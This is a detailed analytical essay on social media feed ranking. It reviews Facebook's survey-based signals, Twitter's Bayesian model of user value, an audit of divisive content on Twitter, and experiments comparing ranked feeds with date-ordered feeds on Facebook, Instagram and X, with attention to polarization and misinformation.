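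Whether Facebook's choice of question was circular depends on how it used the answers. The question may work well for finding misinformation that fact-checkers haven't reached, and Facebook could confirm this with posts it didn't use to choose the question. But the answers are circular as evidence that users independently object to the content, because Facebook would have dropped the question if users had disagreed with the company. The most informative posts are those that the survey and the older measures rate differently, since Facebook could learn something from them that it didn't already believe.

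### "Worth your time" and predicted dislikes

In another test in 2020, Facebook predicted whether users would call a political post "worth your time" and used the prediction to rank political content. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

This is a little surprising, because in Cunningham's experience people often rate misinformation as worth their time. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, similarly notes that someone may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The observations are compatible because the effect of a new signal depends on what it replaces. Suppose engagement predictions give a false post three times the score of a true one, while survey predictions give it a score only 10% higher. Moving some weight from engagement to the survey would reduce the false post's lead, even though the survey still slightly favours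 it.

People can also express disapproval without answering a survey. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes an X in the corner of each post that users can tap to hide the post and see fewer like it. Stray told Hendrix that people use the X quite a bit more than other controls because it is on every post. Even so, negative reactions are about 0.5% as common as positive ones, according to a Facebook analysis that the workshop paper dates to 2022. Facebook used such feedback in a model to predict dislikes, then added the predictions to the ranking and compared the results with a control group.

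| Outcome | Change from control |
|---|---|
| Users call a post "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| Users say it "helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| Users say it "leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" | −8% to −10% |

The survey results are fairly persuasive because Facebook based the model on negative feedback and then measured its success with different questions. A rise in "worth your time" answers would have been weaker evidence if Facebook had trained the model on those answers. The question about useful discussions comes closer to bridging than "bad for the world" does, though it records an opinion about a post, not whether opponents trust each other more. The workshop paper gives no figure for sessions, so it isn't clear whether this model would have run into the same limit as the strong demotion.

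### When a longer test reverses the verdict

The team changed its approach because of the number of sessions in early tests, but early results can be misleading even for a company that cares only about keeping its users.

Facebook ran an experiment, known internally as the "minimal integrity holdout", that removed quality terms from the ranking. Users in the experiment were more active after a month but less active after two years. The terms against clickbait and ad farms, which are websites built mainly to show advertisements, had the biggest impact.

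A slow loss of users is enough to cause such a reversal. In an invented example, removing the protections makes the remaining users 0.45% more active, but an extra 0.05% of users leave each month. Total activity is 0.4% higher than in the comparison group after one month, equal after nine, and about 0.75% lower after two years.

Watch time recovered more quickly after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. It was down at three weeks but not at three months. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, YouTube said it noticed sensational tabloid content on homepages in 2015 and took steps to demote it. The company had a similar experience in 2012, when it began optimizing for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

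The strong demotion of "bad for the world" posts might not have brought the same benefit. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, from sensitive content, such as abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Demoting low-quality content typically helps retention because that content disappoints people, while reducing sensitive content often hurts retention. Clickbait, ad farms and tabloid videos are all low-quality, but users could call either kind of content bad for the world, so a long test might have shown a gain or a loss. Facebook could have found out by applying the strong demotion to everyone except a holdback group for a year or more. If sessions were still lower at the end, the company would have had to decide how many it was willing to lose in exchange for less content that users thought harmful.

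### Ranking by survey answers in 2025 and 2026

Predicted survey answers have since become a regular part of ranking. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) says the company combines predictions based on behaviour with predictions based on surveys, and YouTube lists survey responses among its signals. But the survey questions in Meta's latest reports are about the viewer's own interests and plans, not a post's effect on the world.

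Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey on Reels, Facebook's short videos, which asks a random sample of viewers each day how well a video matches their interests. When Facebook's earlier rules for guessing people's interests marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, ranking with the new model increased total engagement by 5.2% and high survey ratings by 5.4%, and reduced violations of Meta's content standards by 0.34%. The rise in ratings is partly expected, since the model learned to predict answers to the same question. The fall in violations is more independent evidence, but it is small.

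*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compares three survey questions about recommended videos: whether a video was worth the viewer's time, how well it matched the viewer's interests, and how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more like it. The researchers collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. Without any survey answers, their predictions were right 78% of the time. Adding the answers about returning raised this to 83%, while adding answers to either of the other questions made no significant difference.

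They then adjusted the ranking using predicted answers to the question about returning. A video was boosted if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and demoted if it was below 38%, with larger demotions for lower chances. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, give or take 0.026%. For someone who opens the app five times a day, that is one extra visit in about 22 months. Other effects were larger. For example, the prevalence of content that users reported fell by 1.36%, and negative feedback fell by 1.5%.

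These surveys don't all measure the same thing. *Retentive Relevance* reports that people's answers about returning correlate at 0.63 with their "worth your time" answers and at 0.58 with their answers about interests. Correlations this far below 1 suggest that survey results depend considerably on which question a platform asks, although *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of a user's "true satisfaction".

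Bakhshi and colleagues judged the questions partly by how well the answers predicted next-day return, which Meta already measured. Facebook reportedly judged "good for the world" in much the same way, but against its existing measure of misinformation. "Worth your time" adds almost nothing to the prediction of next-day return, although using it had cut views of political misinformation in 2020. The question about returning could also miss harms that "bad for the world" might catch, since a viewer may eagerly come back for videos that insult the other party and never report one. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run benefits to users. Their test ended after two weeks, and YouTube's tabloid demotion still looked like a loss after three.

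## Twitter's engagement signals and what users said they valued

Facebook surveyed people about what they thought of posts, but a survey covers only a tiny fraction of what a platform shows. Twitter tried to get similar information from ordinary behaviour, which it could record for everyone. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) describes a model that estimates whether a user valued a tweet based on what the user did with it. Two years later, Smitha Milli and a different team asked Twitter users directly what they valued.

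### Inferring value from behaviour

A person may reply to a tweet out of anger or click on it just to see what it is about. Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore treat engagement only as evidence of value. They applied this idea to Twitter's automated notifications, such as "User A just tweeted after a long time", and not to the main feed.

They begin with a variable V, which is 1 if the user values the tweet in a notification and 0 if not. Nobody can observe V, so they aim to estimate it from behaviours Twitter can observe, such as opening the notification, liking the tweet or replying to it. They want to calculate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user valued the tweet given all the observed behaviours.

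The next step is to draw a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Arrows run from V to nearly every behaviour. They also run from opening a notification to replying, because nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it first.

The network also requires an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning the researchers assume. In Twitter's notifications tab, users could click "See less often" on a notification. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that nobody does this to a tweet they value, so P(V = 1 | "See less often") = 0. They could therefore treat V as known for the notifications that received this click.

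A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps. Suppose that users value half of all notifications, which is the starting assumption in the paper. They reply to 3% of all notifications, but to only 1% of those on which they click "See less often". If that 1% is typical of unvalued notifications, the reply rate for valued ones must be 5%, since the two rates have to average 3%. Bayes' rule then gives

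P(V = 1 | reply) = (0.5 × 5%) / 3% ≈ 0.83.

The real calculation also has to account for people often opening a tweet before clicking "See less often". To estimate how opening relates to value, the researchers compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. For example, if users opened 5% of the random notifications and 12% of the chosen ones, the opening rate for valued notifications would be 2 × 12 − 5 = 19%.

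Milli, Belli and Hardt call this a rough method that needs care. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, people would click more on its choices for reasons other than value. An estimate meant to improve on engagement metrics could then still contain some of the bias toward engagement.

### What a reply is evidence of

The same behaviour can be evidence that a user values a tweet or that they don't, depending on what else they do. In another invented example, users like 30% of the tweets they value and 10% of those they don't. Among the tweets they like, users reply more often to those they value, but among the tweets they don't like, they reply more often to those they don't value.

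| | User liked the tweet | User did not like it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply if V = 1 | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply if V = 0 | 4% | 6% |
| Estimate of value before the reply | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Estimate of value after the reply | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here using odds. A like makes the odds of value 30 to 10, or 3, which is a probability of 0.75. A reply as well multiplies the odds by 10/4, giving odds of 7.5, or a probability of 0.88. Without a like, the odds are 70 to 90, or about 0.78. A reply then multiplies them by 2/6, giving odds of about 0.26, or a probability of 0.21.

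A ranking formula with one fixed weight for replies can't do this, because a higher chance of a reply always moves the score in the same direction. A Bayesian network can, if it has an arrow from likes to replies. Twitter's network mainly had arrows where one action requires another, and a reply doesn't require a like. But the network showed a similar pattern for time spent in the app. When people entered the app by opening a notification, a long stay raised the estimate of value from 0.69 to 0.91. When they were already in the app and clicked on the notification, a long stay left the estimate almost unchanged, at 0.64 compared with 0.65, which makes sense because the notification hadn't brought them in.

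The model was fitted to three days of data from millions of users, and produced the following order.

| Behaviour | Estimated probability that the user valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Turning off phone notifications | 0.00 |
| Clicking on the notification in the app | 0.65 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watching a video | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.93 |
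| Liking | 0.95 |
| Reposting | 0.96 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.99 |
| Quoting the tweet | 1.00 |

A reply is slightly weaker evidence of value here than a like or a repost, but in the weights Twitter released in 2023, it counted many times more than either. The two scales measure different things, and the 2023 weights were for the feed. Still, it would be hard to justify weighting replies so much more heavily on the grounds that they are better evidence of value.

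The figure for quoting looks too high, since people often quote a tweet to mock it. Perhaps they seldom click "See less often" after mocking a tweet, in which case the anchor would not reflect their contempt.

### Testing the model and its anchor

Papers on recommendation usually report whether a new method increased engagement. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose not to evaluate their method this way because they expect value to differ from engagement. If many clicks come from curiosity or temptation, recommending content based on a better measure of value might well reduce clicks, which would look like a failure if engagement were the test.

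They turn instead to the kinds of evidence educational testers use to judge validity, and examine one in detail: whether the behaviours relate to value as one would expect. Their simplest model treated all behaviours as independent once value (V) is known, and it gave impossible negative probabilities for most of them. A second model, which left out the link between opening a tweet and clicking "See less often", made most behaviours evidence against value. In that model, the probability of value given a click was only 0.32. Adding the link produced the more sensible order in the table.

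That link is a useful discovery about how people use the control. But the researchers added it to the model after seeing results that contradicted their expectations, so the final model's agreement with those expectations is fairly weak evidence. They suggest stronger tests, such as checking whether the estimates predict survey answers, or whether more users complain or quit when Twitter uses the estimates to rank tweets.

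The anchor has several weaknesses. Only people who look at the notifications tab can use it, and few users touch such controls. Those who do may behave differently from everyone else. If, in the first example, they replied to unvalued tweets twice as often as other users do, the true reply rate for unvalued notifications would be about 0.5% instead of 1%, and the probability that a user valued a tweet they replied to would be 0.92 instead of 0.83.

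People may also click "See less often" on something they value. Someone might enjoy a friend's tweets but not want a notification about each one. A positive anchor would have problems too, because people use likes to bookmark tweets or end conversations, as Milli, Belli and Hardt point out.

A more basic limitation is that V stands for value to the user. A partisan who enjoys a cruel joke about the other party may repost it and never click "See less often", so the model would count the joke as valuable. If the same person clicked "See less often" on a courteous argument from an opponent, the model would count that argument as worthless. More data would not correct this, because the model's anchor, the "See less often" click, defines value by what the user wants to see. Estimating value for bridging would require a different anchor, such as users' answers about whether a tweet changed how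 they feel about the other side.

### The audit of Twitter's timeline

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with the latest tweets from accounts they followed.

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalized timeline while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets.

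Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 usable responses.

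Each person rated both timelines, so differences between people don't distort the comparison. The date-ordered timeline also controls for whom people choose to follow. If someone follows only angry accounts, both timelines will contain angry tweets, and only the extra anger in the personalized one is attributed to the ranking.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with date order, in standard deviations |
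|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility toward the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

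Participants reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement timeline. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since Twitter wants people to come back.

In the audit's preprint, which has the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported that an average of about 8.5% of tweets in the date-ordered timeline expressed hostility toward the author's opponents, compared with 11.6% in the engagement timeline. The two timelines contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the difference came mostly from which political tweets Twitter chose. The engagement timeline also contained far fewer tweets from news outlets, which post often and so fill a date-ordered timeline.

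The published abstract says that users "do not prefer" the political tweets the algorithm selected, which is accurate but could suggest that people disliked them. On a scale from −1 (don't want to see such tweets) to 1 (do want to), political tweets averaged 0.47 in the engagement timeline and 0.52 in the date-ordered one. Changing the answer from "yes" to "no" for only about three political tweets in a hundred would produce the whole difference.

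The satisfaction results are also statistically weaker than those for hostility. Neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's 26 outcomes. Both remain significant under the less strict correction the researchers used, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant findings.

The participants were not typical of Twitter users. About 77% leaned left and 53% were under 35. But both left-leaning and right-leaning participants saw more hostility in the engagement timeline and felt worse about the other side after reading it. The results were similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions, political leaning and hostility, so readers' biases probably don't explain the findings about content.

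The audit measured people's reactions immediately after they read a tweet, so it can't show whether those reactions build up into lasting dislike. Experiments that switch people to a date-ordered feed for weeks are better suited to studying that. The audit may also understate the ranking's total effect, because over the years Twitter's recommendations influence whom people follow and what people post, and both shape the date-ordered feed.

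### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant didn't want to see them. For each participant's timeline, they took the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated, breaking ties at random.

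This stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The reduction in hostility came mostly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

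People apparently wanted less hostility toward themselves and less content from their opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate than preference for one's own race or religion, and if so, asking people to reflect would not remove it.

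This part of the study was exploratory and drew on a narrow pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of them, so the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. A platform could choose from far more tweets.

The researchers also tried breaking ties by hostility instead of at random, which gives the user's wishes strict priority over hostility. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers. If someone wants to see 14 of the tweets, for example, four have to be left out, and this version drops the hostile ones first. It greatly reduced hostility toward the other side without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Using hostility as a second criterion could therefore help bridging without overriding anyone's stated preference.

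### Satisfaction and bridging read separately

The three timelines rank differently depending on the goal.

| Comparison | User satisfaction | Bridging |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement instead of date order | Slightly better overall, worse for political tweets | Worse: more hostility, colder feelings about the other side |
| Stated preference instead of engagement | Better by design | Unclear: less hostility overall, fewer tweets from the other side, no significant difference in feelings about it |

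Users were slightly more satisfied with engagement ranking than with date order, and a platform could keep most of that advantage by treating political tweets differently. The timeline based on stated preferences could hardly have done worse than these, because the researchers chose its tweets using the same answers that measure satisfaction. A real platform would have to predict those answers, and such predictions are often poor, so the timeline's advantage is limited evidence of how well the approach would work in practice.

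For bridging, the case against the engagement timeline is much stronger, because it did worse on both hostility and feelings about the other side. The case for using stated preferences instead is less clear. People saw fewer tweets from opponents, but that isn't a failure in itself, because exposure to the other side is a poor measure of understanding. However, if stated preferences improved relations, people should have felt warmer toward the other side after reading those tweets, and the study found no significant difference.

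A company that cared only about satisfaction would have good reason to test ranking by stated preferences, while one pursuing bridging would have reason to test the version that breaks ties in favor of less hostile posts and to measure how users feel about the other side.

### X's ranking since the audit

The audit describes Twitter in February 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that the company did not update the code it released in 2023 until it published a new version in January 2026. Elon Musk, X's owner, said that AI alone had run the feed since November 2025. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, he promised updates every four weeks and wrote, "We know this algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements."

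In documentation updated in May 2026, X (2026) lists 15 actions that its model predicts for each post. Eleven are mostly signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, spending time on a post and following its author. The other four are saying "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. Actions like blocking have negative weights in the score. The documentation doesn't give the weights' values, so readers can't tell how many likes a reply is worth.

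The four negative actions serve a similar purpose to "See less often" in the 2021 model, but people at X still have to choose how much weight to give each one. None of the 15 predictions is a survey answer or measures how a post affects relations between groups.

X's code is now more open than that of most platforms. The May release included a small trained model that outsiders can run. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) describes another release in August and talk of letting the public submit improvements. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that publishing part of the code brings much clarity, partly because the role of X's Grok AI model in choosing posts is unclear.

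Some recent changes to X could matter for bridging. In July 2026 X began boosting replies from people a user follows, Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. That month the company also fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow. MediaPost (2026) suggested that the fix might make X less of a "battleground". X would need to measure hostility before and after the fix to find out.

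The clearest recent sign of X's goals is its focus on time. In October 2026 Musk announced one model to predict more accurately how long people will view a post, and another to find posts they are likely to read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that he also pointed to daily "user active seconds", the total time people spend using X. He said this number was reaching new highs almost every day, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that nobody has independently verified this. X has not disclosed how much the new predictions will count compared with likes and replies.

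In the 2021 model, staying on a tweet for over 20 seconds raised the estimate to 0.99, which gives some support for using viewing time as a sign of value to the user. But those users had chosen to open a notification, while feeds show people posts they didn't ask for. Active seconds are also as ambiguous as comments when used as a sign of bridging.

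## Date-ordered feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

The audit by Milli and colleagues recorded only people's immediate reactions to tweets. Several teams have looked for lasting effects by keeping people for weeks on a feed that shows the newest posts first. This is the simplest alternative to ranking, since it needs no predictions or weights, and some critics of engagement ranking have proposed it to reduce polarization.

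### The 2020 election experiment

Meta tested date-ordered feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, in partnership with 17 academics. According to the project's own announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the academics chose the questions and designs, which Meta could reject only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence (Prithvi Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

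Andrew Guess of Princeton led the experiment on date order with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford. They recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton's school of public affairs. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking. Participants shared data on their activity and answered up to five surveys.

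The researchers expected date order to reduce both affective polarization and disagreement about issues. They also expected it to reduce political knowledge and participation.

What people saw changed considerably. The date-ordered shares in this table follow from the percentage changes that the team reported.

| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, date order | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, date order |
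|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

People also spent less time on the platforms with date-ordered feeds. Because the study attracted heavy users, participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time there than the average US monthly user. Those with the date-ordered feed spent 37% more, which is about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Prithvi Iyer's primer mistakenly gives the 73% figure as a fall. On Instagram, time fell by about 10%. Some of the time went to other apps, and according to the primer, use rose by 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube.

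Participants with date-ordered feeds spent less time on Facebook, so the shares in the table don't show how much of each kind of content they saw in total. If the number of posts they viewed fell in proportion to the time they spent, they saw about 34% more untrustworthy content, 55% less uncivil content and 9% *less* political content than the other participants.

After three months, the two groups did not detectably differ in affective polarization, disagreement about issues, political knowledge or participation. The result for knowledge is less surprising because people with date-ordered feeds probably saw slightly less political content overall, even though it made up a larger share of their feeds.

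### Removing reshares and like-minded sources

Two companion experiments changed the content of the Facebook feed but kept the ranking. In one, also with about 23,000 users, the researchers removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random group for three months. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. Time spent fell by about 5%.

The experiment had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, but participants who saw no reshares knew less about the news. Guess attributes this to more reshared content coming from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In a feed of 1,000 posts, for example, removing reshares would cut about 8 of the 26 posts from untrustworthy sources. If the feed also had 40 reliable reports on politics, it would cut about 20 of them. The loss of knowledge is clear among the participants,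 but it's less certain that Facebook's users in general would have lost as much, because the result comes from the sample's unweighted average, not the average weighted to represent all users.

The other experiment, described earlier, showed people fewer posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages and had no measurable effect on their attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that 143 of the 267 posts a typical participant in the control group viewed each day came from like-minded sources, compared with 92 of 255 in the treatment group. The share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and more of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. People were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

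Time spent did not change significantly in this experiment, so a platform can substantially change the political mix of a feed without people using it much less. The drop in time spent under date order therefore probably has more to do with the feed no longer being based on predictions of what each person wants to see.

### Which ranked feed was the comparison

Date order is always the same rule, but the ranking it replaces differs between platforms and changes from month to month. This variation was the subject of a dispute over the 2020 experiment.

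In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the control group's feed was not Facebook's normal one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess's team did not report. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period from election day, 3 November, to March 2021. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

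As a rough estimate, suppose the measures lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the study and had no effect on date-ordered feeds. The ranked share would then normally have been about 3.4% instead of 2.6%, and date order would have raised it by 28%, not 69%. But election day came 40 days into the 91-day study. If the measures had no effect before then, the normal share would have been about 3.0%, and date order would have raised it by 46%.

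These figures are only indicative. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while Guess's team counted all posts from sources with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have exaggerated the fall they measured. The dates of most of the 63 changes are not public.

Guess's team had anticipated part of the objection, writing in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues reply that a change in the control condition during the experiment is a more serious problem that affects the study's validity.

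Random assignment still gives a fair comparison between date order and the feed that Facebook actually ran in those three months. It doesn't justify a conclusion about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month, so readers who took the study to show that the ranking generally protects people from misinformation went too far. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment may also have understated how much date order would reduce polarization at other times.

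Quality terms create a similar problem even without an emergency. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms compare date order with their full ranking, which includes terms that demote spam, abuse and misinformation. Suppose the engagement terms double the share of abusive posts, and the quality terms then cut it by 60%. The ranked feed would have 20% less abuse than date order, even though ranking by engagement increased abuse. A platform would need a third feed, ranked by engagement without the quality terms, to separate the two effects.

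This may explain why Twitter's own data appear to conflict with the audit by Milli and colleagues, which found less hostility in date order. From 2016 Twitter kept a group of users on date order as a long-term holdback. A 2022 paper reported that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others, but that "marginally abusive" posts were about 8% more common. Twitter's quality terms may have been good at catching abuse as the company defined it, while Milli and colleagues asked readers about attacks on political opponents, which often break no rule. If the 8% refers to the share of posts, people in the holdback still saw about a third fewer abusive posts in total, because they saw fewer posts overall.

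In a shorter Facebook test in 2018, a partly date-ordered feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. The fall of about 20% in 2020 suggests that a ten-day test can miss most of the loss, though the two feeds and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

The experiments may also make date order look less appealing than it could be. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that people's lists of groups, pages and friends only work as a feed when ranking filters them. Someone may join 50 groups because Facebook shows only the best few posts from each. Date order shows that person every post, so whoever posts most often takes up much of the feed. People who had used date order from the start would probably have joined fewer groups.

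### Switching ranking on as well as off

The Meta experiment only moved people off the ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues moved some X users off the ranked feed and others onto it.

The researchers could run this experiment without X's help because the platform lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a date-ordered "Following" feed. In July 2023 they recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov. About 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the date-ordered one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it, and surveyed them again after about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

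The design amounts to two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the ranking on among the 1,206 people who began on date order, and the other measuring the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Date order throughout | Date order, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then date order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
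| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The last two columns barely differ, whereas people who switched from date order to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had always been on it. On an index of all questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved them by 0.02, which was not significant. A small sample can't explain that null result, because the group that switched the ranking off was three times as large and its estimate was more precise.

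Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the ranking was turned on and fell by 0.06 when it was turned off, though the fall was just short of statistical significance. Affective polarization and partisanship did not change significantly in either case.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Compared with the date-ordered feed, the ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Those accounts then appeared in their date-ordered feeds too, because switching the ranking off doesn't undo the follows.

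This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result, since only 599 people ran the extension at the end. People who had chosen date order may also respond differently to ranking. They were older and better educated, and they used X more often. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they can't rule out less visible ones, such as a stronger wish for control. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

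The finding on opinions comes only from X in the summer of 2023. X has since replaced its ranking system, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a company can change its ranking during a study without telling anyone. Their explanation could still apply to other platforms. If Facebook's ranking had already influenced which pages and groups people joined before 2020, three months of date-ordered feeds would not have undone that influence.

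### What the null results rule out

Taken together, these experiments found no detectable effect on affective polarization. Several things could produce this result even if ranking does affect how people feel about their political opponents.

The effect may be too small to detect. The like-minded experiment gives the clearest limits on its size. Its sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations among participants, but the estimates weighted to represent all Facebook users are less precise and rule out only effects larger than about 0.1. If thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.1 standard deviations is 3 points. The gap in the United States has been widening by about half a point a year, so the weighted result is compatible with an effect equal to almost six years of that widening. The experiment is good evidence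 against a dramatic effect, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter nationally.

Date order may also have effects that cancel each other out. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. If less incivility made people slightly warmer toward opponents and more political and untrustworthy content made them slightly colder, average feelings toward opponents would not change. The experiment on X reduces this concern only a little, because turning the ranking on also changed many things at once.

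Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, say possible reasons for their results include the short three-month study period, people's years of earlier use of these platforms, and their other sources of information. Nyhan's team found no sign that the effect depended on a person's age or years on Facebook, but they say their design can't capture effects that accumulated before the study began. They also suggest that adding like-minded content could do more harm than removing it does good.

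Twitter had an experiment long enough to study slow effects, since some users had used date-ordered feeds for about six years by 2022. The published figures cover how much those users saw and how much of it was abusive, but not how they felt about the other party. A few thousand survey answers from that group and a comparison group would have been more informative about slow effects than any of the three-month studies.

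The experiment on X addresses part of the objection. If ranking affects people mainly when they first encounter it, switching it off should have little effect and switching it on should have more. This happened for policy opinions, but affective polarization still didn't change. Gauthier and colleagues think it may be too rigid to change in seven weeks. Their estimate was also fairly precise. Switching ranking on changed a combined index of partisanship and affective polarization by −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, calculated from the p-value. A sizable immediate effect on affective polarization therefore looks unlikely for that version of X's ranking, but a slow one remains possible.

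No experiment has tested what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the 2020 study. Participants with date-ordered feeds still read posts written for ranked feeds, and ranking still influenced what their friends reshared. This interference would make the difference between the groups smaller than the effect of abolishing ranking for everyone, though it's hard to say by how much. If a whole country switched to date order, publishers might write fewer angry headlines, or they might post every ten minutes to stay at the top.

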